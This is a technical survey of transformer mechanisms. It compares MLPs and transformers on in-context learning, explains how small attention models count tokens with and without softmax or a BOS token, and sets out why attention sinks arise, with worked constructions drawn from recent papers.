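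The classification task uses points from 2,048 clusters, each with one of 32 labels. Each prompt contains eight labelled points, four from each of two clusters, and then an unlabelled point from one of the same clusters. Each cluster keeps its label throughout training, so a model could memorise the labels and ignore the examples. To detect this, Tong and Pehlevan also tested the models on new clusters and on swapped labels.

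Tong and Pehlevan measured compute as the number of arithmetic operations in one training step times the number of steps, and compared models of many sizes at equal totals. The amount of data still varied. With 128 new prompts per step, the longest MLP runs on regression used 262 million prompts and the longest transformer runs used 77 million. They acknowledge that unlimited data helps the MLP and expect transformers to do better when data is scarce. Their transformers also had only one attention head per layer.

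### Where each architecture did better

With enough compute, all three architectures came close to the lowest possible error on regression, though transformers did somewhat better with less compute. On classification, all three reached almost zero loss, and plain MLPs were slightly ahead at low compute. The MLPs at first guessed between the two labels in the prompt, then learned to pick the one that belonged to the query. MixiT, whose mixing is random and fixed, never progressed beyond this kind of guessing in the retrieval task.

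As the number of training tasks grew, all three architectures switched from memorising the tasks to learning from the prompt. Plain MLPs needed somewhat more tasks than transformers did to make the switch.

On regression prompts with more than 26 examples, plain MLPs did no better than a model that always answers zero, although more examples should make $\beta$ easier to infer. The MLP-Mixer stayed close to the optimum, and so did the transformer, though less consistently. *Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning*, also from 2024, suggests a remedy. MLPs given whole prompts improved with more training tasks. Once they also received features computed by an attention-like formula, they improved with more examples per prompt as well.

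Plain MLPs handled longer classification prompts better. But every prompt in the supplementary tests of prompt length contained only two labels, so a longer prompt mostly repeated the same information. When each prompt used entirely new clusters and had 16 or more examples, no architecture did better than guessing between the two labels.

Tong and Pehlevan also used three tasks adapted from psychology, which depend on relations between points in a plane. In match-to-sample, the model sees five points on a circle and must pick the one closest to a sixth. In the two oddball tasks, it must find the one point out of six that lies away from a cluster or a line. Plain MLPs reached a lower loss with less compute on all three, though only narrowly on the line task. They also kept working when the circle's radius changed after training, while the transformer quickly got worse. The transformers had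 at most four layers and 32 channels, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

After training on match-to-sample with the points in clockwise order, all the models did poorly when the order was scrambled. Although the transformer applies the same weights at every position, it also receives position information, and it too relied on the order.

### How fixed weights compare tokens

If one vector contains the whole prompt, each token occupies its own block of channels. Mixing channels then also mixes tokens, so a neuron can read from several tokens at once.

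Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, show how four ReLU neurons can decide whether two tokens are the same. Let $u$ and $v$ be the sums of the two tokens' coordinates. Two neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(u+v)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-u-v)$, which add up to $|u+v|$. The other two compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(u-v)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(v-u)$, which add up to $|u-v|$. The output is

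$$f=|u+v|-\rho\,|u-v| ,$$

where $\rho$ is a large positive constant, and a positive output means "same". With $\rho=10$, the pair $(3,3)$ gives 6 and the pair $(3,7)$ gives −30. The network makes a mistake when different tokens have similar sums: $(3,\,3.5)$ gives 1.5. For random tokens, it recognises a difference with probability $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\rho$, which is 94% for $\rho=10$ and 99.4% for $\rho=100$.

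Trained MLPs developed weights close to this pattern when training changed their hidden layer substantially. MLPs whose hidden layer changed little needed many more training symbols. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, the MLP that received two joined tokens also generalised sooner than the transformer.

An MLP can extend such a comparison to a full lookup. Take "A 3 B 7 A" again, with A coded as 1 and B as 2. Let $k_1$ be the number at position 1, $v_1$ and $v_2$ the numbers at positions 2 and 4, and $q$ the number at position 5. The first two layers compute

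$$s=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(q-k_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(k_1-q)\big),$$

which is 1 if the query matches the first key and 0 if it matches the second. The earlier selection formula, $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_1-10(1-s))+\mathrm{ReLU}(v_2-10s)$, then returns 3. If the last token is B, the same weights return 7. The weights are fixed, but the text determines which neurons are active.

Regression is harder to build this way because it requires products of numbers from different tokens. Attention computes such products directly, while a ReLU network has to approximate them. Tong and Pehlevan found that an MLP learned match-to-sample with the least compute when they supplied the dot products between the points as inputs. On the line task, an MLP given the same kind of input also needed extra layers.

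An earlier proof by Boix-Adsera and colleagues shows that MLPs cannot apply a relation such as "same" to symbols missing from the training data if every symbol has a separate input channel at every position, because training then provides no information about the new symbols' channels. Tong and Pehlevan avoid this by converting each symbol into a vector, using the same embedding matrix at both positions. They trained an MLP on half of a set of symbols and tested it on the other half. Its accuracy was clearly above chance when the set had more than about 512 symbols, and almost perfect when it had more than 4,096.

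### The cost of separate weights for every position

Each weight in the lookup network belongs to a particular position, so the network needs few weights for five tokens but many for ordinary text. Suppose each token has 768 channels, as in the smallest GPT-2. A text of 1,024 tokens is then a vector with 786,432 coordinates. A dense layer of 3,072 neurons, which connects every input to every neuron, needs $786{,}432\times3{,}072$, or about 2.4 billion, weights.

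| Layer (ignoring biases) | Weights at 1,024 tokens | Weights at 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dense layer from the whole text to 3,072 neurons | 2.42 billion | 4.83 billion |
| Dense layer from the whole text to a new vector at every position | 618 billion | 2.47 trillion |
| One token-mixing matrix shared by all channels, as in a Mixer | 1.05 million | 4.19 million |
| Attention layer | 2.36 million | 2.36 million |

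Like MLP-Mixer's token-mixing weights, the dense layer accepts sequences only up to a fixed length, and shorter ones need padding. When Tong and Pehlevan varied the number of examples within a single model, they filled the unused positions with zeros.

A rule learned at one position also does not automatically apply at another. If we add a token with code 0 at the start of "A 3 B 7 A", the lookup network reads 0 as the first key, 1 and 2 as the values, and 7 as the query. It then returns 2, the code for B, instead of 3. An induction head would still find the earlier A, because it compares tokens by content and uses the same weights for every pair of positions.

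Position-specific weights help when the relevant positions never change. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, gave models 16 random bits and asked for 16 outputs. Each output depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of ones, and the positions of those bits were the same in every sequence. An MLP-Mixer learned the task about ten times faster than a transformer. With 32 bits, it was the only architecture they tested that made any progress. The transformer learned almost immediately when the researchers raised the attention scores at the right positions, so its main difficulty was finding them.

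The ranking reversed on cellular automata, where the transformer did better than the Mixer. Each cell's next value depends on the cell and its two neighbours, and this pattern is the same at every position. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the Mixer had to learn the pattern separately at each position.

Separate weights can also increase the amount of training data needed. In *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025) study prompts with $N$ tokens of $d$ numbers each, plus an instruction that names the $q$ tokens that matter. They prove that a feedforward network of any size needs a number of training prompts at least proportional to $Nd$. For a one-layer transformer with at least $q$ heads, the number of prompts needed hardly depends on $N$. A one-layer transformer with fewer heads cannot learn the task, however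 much data it is trained on.

The proof for feedforward networks relies on their fully connected first layer. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, each neuron's trained input weights are a combination of the training prompts. If there are fewer prompts than input coordinates, changing the input in some directions does not affect the network's output. This is consistent with the 2024 experiments, which used regression prompts with 81 coordinates and unlimited training data.

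Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* that gradient descent can find the transformer's solution on a related task, and that this solution also works at other prompt lengths.

### A universality theorem and its limits

Classical theory implies that an MLP can represent in-context learning for prompts of a fixed length, because a large enough MLP can approximate any continuous function of its inputs on a bounded set. Kratsios and Furuya (2025), in *Is In-Context Universality Enough?*, prove a version for contexts in which order does not matter. They represent a context by its distinct tokens and their relative frequencies, with at most $N$ distinct tokens in a window of length $C$. For any continuous function of such a context and a query, some ReLU MLP approximates the function as closely as desired,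 except on a small set of inputs.

Transformers have the same property, so Kratsios and Furuya conclude that it cannot explain why transformers do better in practice. They suggest other explanations, such as more stable training or the kinds of solution that training favours.

The construction works like a lookup table. It divides the possible contexts and queries into small regions, chooses a representative point in each, and returns the function's value at that point for the whole region. The bounds on the network's depth and width both contain the factor $N^{2C}$. For seven tokens, six of them different, this factor is $6^{14}$, or about 78 billion, before multiplying by the token dimension and by a term that grows with the required accuracy.

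These are upper bounds, and real tasks may need far less. With eight distinct examples, as in the regression task, the factor is $8^{16}$, about 280 trillion, but the trained MLPs had at most eight hidden layers of 2,048 neurons. The theorem also does not show that training would find suitable weights, or how much data it would take. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, MLPs can reach the best possible worst-case rate at which error falls as data increases. That rate can still be slow. Tong and Pehlevan leave open how MLPs compare with transformers on real tasks at scale.

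### Why this does not locate the behaviour in a transformer's MLPs

The MLPs in these experiments and theorems receive many positions at once, while an MLP inside a transformer receives one at a time. In the 768-channel example, the transformer's MLP receives 768 numbers rather than 786,432, and adding neurons doesn't change that. If attention heads first copy two tokens into separate channels at one position, the four neurons from the same-different network can compare them.

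The designer also decides how much of the input counts as one position. Tong and Pehlevan tested the effect of this choice on ordinary regression, where $\beta$ never changes and each input is a list of 64 numbers. A transformer that treated every number as a token needed far more compute than an MLP. Grouping the numbers into larger tokens narrowed the gap. With all 64 in one token, attention had only one position to operate on, so the transformer was almost the same network as the MLP and performed about equally well. A language model usually receives one word or piece of a word per position, so learning from examples in its prompt requires attention or another token-mixing layer.

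## Counting tokens with and without softmax

An induction head copies one earlier token, whereas counting a token depends on all of its occurrences. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2025) studies counting with the histogram task, in which a model must output, at every position, how often the token there occurs in the whole sequence. For [A, B, D, D, B, B], the correct output is [1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3]. The tokens can be compared in either the attention layer or the MLP. Which of the two a small model can use depends largely on whether attention uses softmax and whether the sequence has a BOS token.

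The models had one attention head followed by an MLP with one hidden layer, with no causal mask and no position information. Each sequence had ten tokens from an alphabet of 32 types. Behrens and colleagues varied the embedding size $d$ and the number $p$ of hidden neurons from 1 to 128, and trained five models for each combination. Some models used fixed mixing, with one learned matrix of weights for all sequences. Others used dot-product mixing, which computes the weights from the tokens as ordinary attention does. They trained both kinds with and without softmax, and the dot-product models also with and without a BOS token.

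The head adds a weighted sum of embeddings to the token's own embedding:

$$x_i'=x_i+\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j .$$

The MLP reads $x_i'$ and picks one of the ten possible counts.

### Relation-based counting

In relation-based counting, attention compares each token with all the others, and a single MLP neuron reads the total. Take an alphabet of four, with A as $(1,0,0,0)$, B as $(0,1,0,0)$ and so on, and let the BOS token be their sum, $(1,1,1,1)$. Without softmax, the attention weights are just dot products. At a position with B, the BOS token gets weight 1, each of the three Bs gets 1, and the other tokens get 0. The mixed vector is

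$$(0,1,0,0)+(1,1,1,1)+3\cdot(0,1,0,0)=(1,5,1,1).$$

The neuron adds up the coordinates and gets 8. At the position with A, the vector is $(3,1,1,1)$ and the sum is 6. In general the sum is $T+\text{count}+1$, where $T$ is the alphabet size. The BOS token contributes $T$ and the token's own embedding contributes 1. A bias of $-(T+1)$ leaves the bare count. (The paper's appendix prints a bias of $-T$, which leaves the count plus one.)

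The output layer then turns this number into an answer by giving each possible count a score. Each score is a linear function of the neuron's value $y$, with a steeper slope for higher counts. For counts of 1, 2 and 3, the scores $y$, $2y-1.5$ and $3y-4$ work, because the first is highest when $y$ is below 1.5, the second between 1.5 and 2.5, and the third above 2.5. The neuron's value therefore only has to fall in a different interval for each count, and doesn't have to equal the count.

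Without softmax, the BOS token is optional. Behrens and colleagues add $(1,1,1,1)$ to every ordinary embedding instead, so A becomes $(2,1,1,1)$. Two different tokens now have a dot product of 6 and two equal ones a dot product of 7. If the neuron reads a direction in which every token has the value 1, its input is

$$1+\sum_j a_{ij},$$

or one plus the total attention weight. The total is 37 at A, 38 at each D and 39 at each B, so every match raises it by one.

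### Inventory-based counting

With fixed mixing, only the MLP can compare tokens. In inventory-based counting, attention only averages the sequence. For the six-letter example, the average is $(0.17,\,0.5,\,0,\,0.33)$, which gives the frequency of each letter. The skip connection adds the current token, so when that token is B, the MLP receives $(0.17,\,1.5,\,0,\,0.33)$.

The MLP has one neuron for each token type. Each neuron subtracts 1 from its own coordinate and applies ReLU. At B, only the B neuron outputs a nonzero value, 0.5, and multiplying it by the length of 6 gives a count of 3. At A, the vector is $(1.17,\,0.5,\,0,\,0.33)$, so the A neuron outputs 0.17, and multiplying by 6 gives a count of 1 after rounding. The current token selects which frequency to read, much as the number $s$ selected between two stored values in the earlier lookup example.

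The MLP needs one neuron for each token type, so it needs 32 neurons for 32 token types and would need 50,000 for a vocabulary of 50,000.

### Why softmax loses the total

Relation-based counting fails when dot-product attention uses softmax, even though matching tokens still get more weight. The neuron in that method receives $1+\sum_j a_{ij}$, and softmax fixes the sum at one, so the neuron receives 2 at every position, whatever the count. Behrens and colleagues explain that the method fails because any direction that all tokens share carries no information after mixing.

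They add that the symmetry of the task forces the model to use a shared direction. A short argument shows that other directions don't help a single neuron either. Let $c_t$ be the value that the neuron reads from token type $t$. Its input at any position is the current token's value plus a weighted average of all the values, so it lies between $2c_{\min}$ and $2c_{\max}$. The input reaches each extreme when a sequence repeats one token type ten times, so the right answer at both extremes is 10. Because the output layer assigns each answer a single interval, every input between them also gets the answer 10. No choice of weights therefore solves the task with softmax, no BOS token and one hidden neuron.

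Using one neuron per token type avoids this problem, because each neuron can respond to its own token's share of the attention. If matching tokens score 1 and others score 0, the current letter's share in the six-letter example is 0.35 at A, 0.58 at D and 0.73 at B, so the model can still distinguish the counts.

This works only because every sequence has the same length. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) points out that writing a sequence twice doubles every count but leaves every softmax average unchanged. A softmax model without position information or a BOS token can therefore recover proportions but not counts. The output of plain ReLU attention doubles when the sequence is repeated, as counting requires, though this makes it unsuitable for averages.

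### How a BOS token restores the count

The model never has to count the BOS token, so this token can have a direction of its own. In a sequence of $L$ tokens, at a position whose token occurs $k$ times, its attention weight is

$$a_{\mathrm{BOS}}=\frac{e^{s_0}}{e^{s_0}+k\,e^{s_1}+(L-k)\,e^{s_2}},$$

where $s_0$ is the score of the BOS token, $s_1$ the score of a matching token and $s_2$ the score of any other token. If $s_1$ is larger than $s_2$, each additional match makes the denominator larger and the BOS weight smaller. With scores of 1, 1 and 0, the weight is 0.26 at A, 0.22 at D and 0.20 at B. The weights still sum to one, but the part that goes to ordinary tokens now varies with the count.

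One neuron can read the BOS weight, and the output layer can map its values to counts. High counts are harder to separate. In a sequence of ten tokens, the weight falls by 0.020 between counts of 1 and 2 but only by about 0.006 between 9 and 10.

The BOS token also solves the problem of varying length. If non-matching tokens score low enough to have negligible weight, and the BOS token scores the same as each of the $k$ matching tokens ($s_0=s_1$), the BOS weight is $1/(k+1)$ for any sequence length $L$.

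Any direction that one token has and the others lack can serve as the marker. Yehudai and colleagues describe a construction called CountAttend, for a model that must count the occurrences of the last token. It uses a position vector to mark the last position instead of a BOS token. If the last token occurs $k$ times and attention goes only to matches, each match gets a weight of $1/k$, so the attention output contains the marker with strength $1/k$.

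### What the trained models learned

The table gives the number of hidden neurons in each construction when embeddings are at least as large as the alphabet of 32.

| Mixing | BOS token | Softmax | Hidden neurons | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | no | with or without | 32 | inventory-based |
| Dot product | no | without | 1 | relation-based |
| Dot product | no | with | 32 | inventory-based |
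| Dot product | yes | with or without | 1 | relation-based |

Training mostly reproduced this pattern. With embeddings larger than the alphabet, the BOS models reached close to 100% accuracy with or without softmax. The model without softmax or a BOS token did about as well with a single neuron. With softmax added, that model came close to 100% only when both the embedding size and the number of neurons exceeded about 32.

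Behrens and colleagues inspected the attention weights and fed artificial mixtures of embeddings into the MLP to see which method a model had learned. One BOS model with softmax and only two hidden neurons was 99.9% accurate. The weight on its BOS token tracked the count. Changing the BOS embedding's share of the mixture changed the MLP's output, but swapping the other tokens made no difference. The model had reversed one detail of the construction, giving matching tokens less weight than non-matching ones. By the formula above, its BOS weight should therefore rise with the count instead of falling.

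The inventory-based models behaved differently. In a fixed-mixing model with 64 neurons and 100% accuracy, each position gave itself a weight of about 0.16 and every other position about 0.09, regardless of the tokens. When the researchers fed its MLP mixtures of B, C and D, the answer depended mainly on the share of the letter they had added as the current token. A dot-product model with softmax and no BOS token showed the same dependence, even though its attention distinguished matching from non-matching tokens.

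These tests are good evidence about the MLPs because they show how changing the input affects the output. But they cover only a few selected models, and the learned weights do not match the constructions exactly.

Behrens and colleagues also trained two-layer models. These were generally slightly more accurate, but the same architectures succeeded and failed in roughly the same ranges. The pattern also largely held with alphabets of 15 or 64 types. With 30-token sequences and the same amount of training, accuracy fell well below what the constructions can achieve.

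### Embeddings smaller than the alphabet

If there are fewer embedding dimensions than token types, some embeddings must overlap, so one token partly counts as another. Without softmax, these errors add up over the sequence. Trained dot-product models with small embeddings tended to overcount.

Small errors are harmless as long as the neuron's value stays in the right interval. For ten-token sequences, relation-based counting with one neuron works with overlaps up to about $1/17$. With 32 neurons, the limit rises to $1/3$ because each overlap enters both the attention weight and the neuron's match, so it is squared and becomes smaller.

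A result called the Welch bound gives the smallest possible value for the largest overlap among $T$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions:

$$\sqrt{\frac{T-d}{d\,(T-1)}} .$$

For 32 token types, the one-neuron limit requires at least 30 dimensions, including one for the shared direction, and the 32-neuron limit requires at least 8. (The paper gives 7, but the bound at 7 dimensions is 0.34, just above $1/3$.) Suitable vectors do not always exist in so few dimensions. The best set Behrens and colleagues could construct for the 32-neuron case had 12 dimensions.

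Softmax helps here because it can amplify small differences in score. If matching tokens score 1 and the others score 0.9, multiplying all the scores by 100 before the softmax leaves each non-matching token with less than 0.005% of the weight of a match. The embeddings then only need to be distinguishable, so binary codes are enough. This construction needs $\lceil\log_2(T+1)\rceil+2$ dimensions, which is 8 for 32 types (the paper again prints 7). It works with one neuron if there is a BOS token and with 32 otherwise.

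In theory, four dimensions are enough for any alphabet if the BOS model computes with sufficient precision, but none of the trained models learned such a solution. With small embeddings, the BOS model with softmax often came close to perfect accuracy, though results varied widely between training runs. Models with frozen random embeddings did worse, which suggests that training arranges the embeddings to reduce interference.

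### Longer texts and larger counts

A single hidden neuron is enough in these models partly because the output layer has a separate score for each of the ten possible counts. CountAttend has to return one number instead, so its MLP must convert $1/k$ back into $k$. A ReLU MLP can only approximate this conversion with straight line segments, and it needs more neurons as the possible counts become larger.

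Yehudai and colleagues state that the number of neurons must grow in proportion to the text length $n$. That seems too pessimistic if the model may round its answer. One linear piece can cover counts from $a$ to $b$ with an error of at most $(\sqrt b-\sqrt a)^2/2$, so slightly more than $\sqrt n$ pieces keep the error below one half. For a text of 100 tokens, that means about ten neurons instead of 100, though the MLP still has to grow with the text.

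They also trained small transformers on sequences of 50 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 400. The error rose sharply as soon as the sequences were longer than 50 tokens. As the number of token types grew beyond the number of embedding dimensions, accuracy fell steadily until the models did no better than always guessing the average count. Larger embeddings delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

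*Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) removes the MLP to isolate the effect of softmax. One head reads a text of up to $L$ characters followed by a boundary token, which acts as the BOS token. A linear readout must give the number of spaces to within one half. Without softmax, every space adds the same vector, so one set of weights gives the exact count at any length.

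With softmax, exact counting is impossible, and their construction gives the estimate

$$\hat y=\frac{\gamma\,n}{n+m+\gamma}$$

for $n$ spaces and $m$ letters, where $\gamma$ is the weight of the boundary token relative to one space. The error can be as large as $L^2/(L+\gamma)$. A $\gamma$ of 200 is enough for 10 characters, but 100 characters need about 20,000. Nearly all the attention then goes to the boundary token, and the readout has to magnify the small remainder. Shaffy and colleagues prove that the embeddings and readout weights must grow in proportion to $L$.

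Layer normalisation changes how large the weights must be. If it comes after attention and has a learned scale, the weights need to grow only as $L^{3/4}$. If it comes before attention and has no learned scale, the model cannot count beyond a limit of order $e^{\sqrt d}$, however large the readout weights are. This limit hardly matters for large models, since $e^{\sqrt d}$ is about a trillion for 768 channels.

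Replacing the single number with a separate score for each count keeps the weights small but requires $L+1$ output vectors. The scores for neighbouring counts also get closer together as texts get longer. In trained models, the smallest gap between the correct score and the next-highest score fell from about $10^{-3}$ for texts of 100 characters to $10^{-6}$ for texts of 1,000.

### Counting in large models

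Large language models have many heads and layers, so they do not have to use either of the two small circuits. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model must track the number of characters since the last line break, which requires adding up token lengths but not comparing tokens.

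Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream separately for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Replacing the current count's average with that of another count within these dimensions changed the model's prediction about the line break.

Several attention heads build the curve together. In the first layer, each head's output moves almost along a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. Five heads in that layer account for 93% of the variance in the character count, and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single straight line would need either very long vectors or very small gaps between counts, the same trade-off that Shaffy and colleagues found. Haiku's attention heads therefore do the adding up, but they don't produce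 a single total that one neuron could read.

Other models often give a wrong count even though the right one seems to be available. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight chat models on counting lists of 3 to 15 items. On lists of common words, accuracy ranged from about 30% to 89%. When a model was wrong, a linear probe (a simple predictor trained on the model's activations) still recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases, against about 7% with shuffled labels. The paper concludes that the models usually form the count and then fail to report it. However, the answer comes at a later position when the list is longer, so the probe may partly be detecting position.

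They then tried to repair the errors by rescaling the output of a late MLP layer. This fixed 20% and 25% of odd-length errors in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes a similar error. When they applied the rescaling to all lists in one of the Qwen models, it corrected 84 answers and spoiled 182. The late MLP clearly affects the answer, but these results do not show that it does the counting.

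*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) likewise attributes counting errors to a failure to route information within the model. In models that process images, *Counting Circuits* (2026) identifies four kinds of attention head that matter for counting objects, including one that aggregates the count. Together with the Haiku result, these findings suggest that attention often aggregates counts in large models. The histogram task tests whether a model compares tokens in attention or in its MLPs, but none of these studies tests this in a large model.

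### Where the comparison is located

The histogram task always requires token mixing, because changing one token can change the correct answer at another position. The comparison between tokens can happen in either attention or the MLP. If attention can pass on a total, the MLP needs only one neuron. Softmax attention can't pass on a total unless the model has a BOS token or another marker, and without one the MLP has to distinguish the token types itself.

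Relation-based counting needs fewer neurons than fixed mixing, but not always fewer parameters. With embeddings of size 32, its query and key matrices bring the total to about 2,100 parameters, not counting the embeddings, while fixed mixing with 32 neurons needs only about 1,500. Softmax and a BOS token allow relation-based counting to use embeddings of size 8, which reduces its total to about 160. Behrens and colleagues found their most parameter-efficient trained models at about this embedding size.

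When a model has enough neurons for either method, we can't tell from its architecture which one it uses. Behrens and colleagues looked for signs of an inventory in the MLP weights of such models. In models that could only use inventory-based counting, 32 directions in the first weight matrix stood out, one for each token type. In models that could use either method, one direction was often much stronger than the others, as we would expect from relation-based counting, but there was still a small drop in strength after the 32nd. These models may have learned a mixture of the two methods.

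## Heads that must output nothing

A counting head is useful at every position, but many heads are useful only at a few. An MLP neuron with ReLU can simply output zero where it isn't useful. A softmax head can't do this, because its attention weights must sum to one even when no token in the text is relevant.

The head can still write almost nothing if it gives nearly all its weight to a token whose value is close to zero. In trained language models, this is usually the first token, often BOS. Researchers call a token an attention sink if many positions give it a disproportionate share of their attention. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) defines position $s$ as an $\epsilon$-sink for a set of reading positions if $a_{is}\ge1-\epsilon$ for every $i$ in the set. The bias token in the construction that turned neurons into heads works similarly.

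Sinks take up much of the attention in large models. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B goes to the BOS token in a typical prompt.

### A task that forces a sink

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Yuval Ran-Milo proves that some tasks leave softmax attention no alternative. Each text in his task starts with BOS and contains one trigger token at a random position $j$. Three channels mark whether a token is BOS, the trigger or an ordinary token. The remaining channels hold random content, except at BOS, where they are zero. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens after BOS so far, including the trigger itself. Everywhere else it must output zero:

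$$y_j=\frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j}x_k,\qquad y_i=0\ \text{ for } i\neq j .$$

The loss is the largest error at any position of any possible text. For a model with one attention layer, the theorem states that a small enough loss guarantees a sink. For any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, there is an $\eta$ such that every softmax model with a loss of at most $\eta$ satisfies

$$a_{i1}\ge 1-\varepsilon\quad\text{at every non-trigger position } i,$$

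with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the texts. For several layers the guarantee is weaker. If the trigger is at position 3 or later, at least one layer has $a_{i1}\ge1-\varepsilon$ at some position $i$ that holds neither BOS nor the trigger. With ReLU attention, in contrast, one layer can solve the task with zero loss and no weight on BOS at all.

### Why the weight has to go to BOS

Let $u(x)=xW_{OV}$ be what the head would write if it gave all its attention to the token $x$. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so the head writes $u(\mathrm{BOS})$ there. The correct output is zero, so $u(\mathrm{BOS})$ has length at most $\eta$.

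When an ordinary token $z$ is at position 2, the head writes $a_{21}\,u(\mathrm{BOS})+a_{22}\,u(z)$, which must also have length at most $\eta$. The BOS part has length at most $\eta$, so $a_{22}\,u(z)$ has length at most $2\eta$. Adding more tokens can only lower the softmax weight of those already there, so a similar bound, $4\eta$, holds whenever one ordinary token attends to another. Each ordinary token must therefore have either a small weight or a small value.

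Suppose that, as the loss goes to zero, a fixed share of texts still have a position before the trigger where BOS gets less than $1-\varepsilon$ of the weight. Some ordinary token then gets at least a fixed weight $\gamma$ at that position, so the length of its value is at most $4\eta/\gamma$ and also shrinks to zero.

These vanishing values prevent the head from producing the correct output at the trigger. Because the content is random, the tokens with vanishing values include two, $z$ and $z'$, that differ in only one content channel. Place each of them between BOS and a trigger $t$ at position 3. The correct outputs are $(z+t)/2$ and $(z'+t)/2$, which differ by $(z-z')/2$. But BOS, $z$ and $z'$ contribute almost nothing, so in both texts the head outputs little more than a multiple of $u(t)$. Changing the weight on the trigger changes the length of that vector but not its direction. With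 two or more content channels, we can always choose $z$ and $z'$ so that their difference does not lie along $u(t)$. The error therefore cannot go to zero, which contradicts the assumption.

For example, suppose the head splits its weight evenly between BOS and $z$ at position 2, and its error never exceeds 0.01. Then $0.5\,u(z)$ has length at most 0.02, so $u(z)$ has length at most 0.04. If $z$ has a content entry of 0.8, the correct average at the trigger includes 0.4 from that entry, which is ten times the most that $z$ can contribute.

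Positions after the trigger need a separate argument. When the trigger is at position 2, the head has to write the trigger token itself, so the trigger's value cannot be small. Later positions must therefore give the trigger almost no attention weight. Moving the trigger to the end of the text puts those positions before it, so the first argument applies.

In the much simpler ReLU solution, the head's query reads only the channel that marks the trigger, so at all other positions every score is zero and the head writes nothing. At the trigger, each token after BOS scores 1, and dividing the sum by the number of these tokens gives the average. Ran-Milo notes that adding the same division to softmax attention would not remove the need for a sink.

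He tested the theorems on texts of 16 tokens, training each model until the largest error in a batch fell below 0.01. In a softmax model with one layer and one head, every non-trigger position put nearly all its attention weight on BOS, and this hardly varied across 1,000 test texts. A ReLU model reached similar accuracy with almost no weight on BOS. In a softmax model with two layers of two heads, all four heads developed strong sinks. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, at least one head in the last layer had no sink, which the weaker theorem for several layers allows. None of the deeper ReLU models developed a sink.

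### Where the theorems apply

The one-layer proof uses only two properties of softmax. The weights sum to at least some positive constant, and adding a token never increases another token's weight. The theorem therefore also covers other forms of attention with these properties.

The proofs also assume one head per layer and leave out skip connections and MLPs. Adding an MLP and a skip connection makes the sink unnecessary. Suppose all entries lie between −1 and 1. A head gives BOS a very low score and all other tokens equal scores, and writes their average into spare channels at every position. Let $v$ be one entry of that average and let $t$ be 1 at the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Two neurons can then compute

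$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v-(1-t)\big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(-v-(1-t)\big),$$

which equals $v$ at the trigger and 0 everywhere else. The MLP writes this result into the output channels. The head never switches off, but the block still outputs nothing where it should. The sink is therefore required only if the attention layer itself has to write nothing. It is still the cheaper solution, because the MLP needs two neurons for every entry and the residual stream needs spare channels.

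Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, point out that Ran-Milo's proof also assumes that any two tokens that occur together in the task can occur at positions 2 and 3. The proof uses this assumption when it moves tokens to the start of the text. Without it, Súkeník and colleagues prove the more general result that, under conditions that they checked in trained language models, a head writes zero at a position exactly when it has a sink there.

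### Two idle heads in language models

Some heads in real models behave much like the head in this task. Barbero and colleagues examined one in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS. In their example, the apostrophe had the largest value and BOS the smallest, so the head wrote much more after an apostrophe than it did otherwise.

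The condition can also be a kind of text rather than a token. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) describes a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B that is active on GitHub code and dormant on Wikipedia prose, where nearly all its attention goes to the first token. Setting the head's output to zero made the model's predictions clearly worse on code but hardly changed them on Wikipedia. This is better evidence than the attention pattern because it measures the head's effect on the predictions.

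### Other explanations of sinks

Both heads fit the theorem, but two examples do not show that it explains every sink. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. A head that attends to BOS leaves the vectors at other positions nearly unchanged, which helps prevent rank collapse. To test this, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through the model. It spread much further when they removed the BOS token, and the attention weights became more even. However, removing BOS may also give the model inputs unlike those in training, which could cause part of this effect.

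Súkeník and colleagues tested whether more uniform attention still makes tokens more similar when skip connections and value matrices are included. In theory it need not, because a suitable value matrix can counteract the averaging. But in most heads of the language models they measured, tokens did become more similar as attention became more uniform.

This still doesn't explain why the attention goes to BOS, because a head in which each token attends only to itself also prevents mixing. Such a head can also write something useful, much as an MLP does. Súkeník and colleagues found these heads in trained models, but sinks are more common. They suggest this is because sinks need smaller weights than these heads over a wide range of settings, and training usually penalises large weights.

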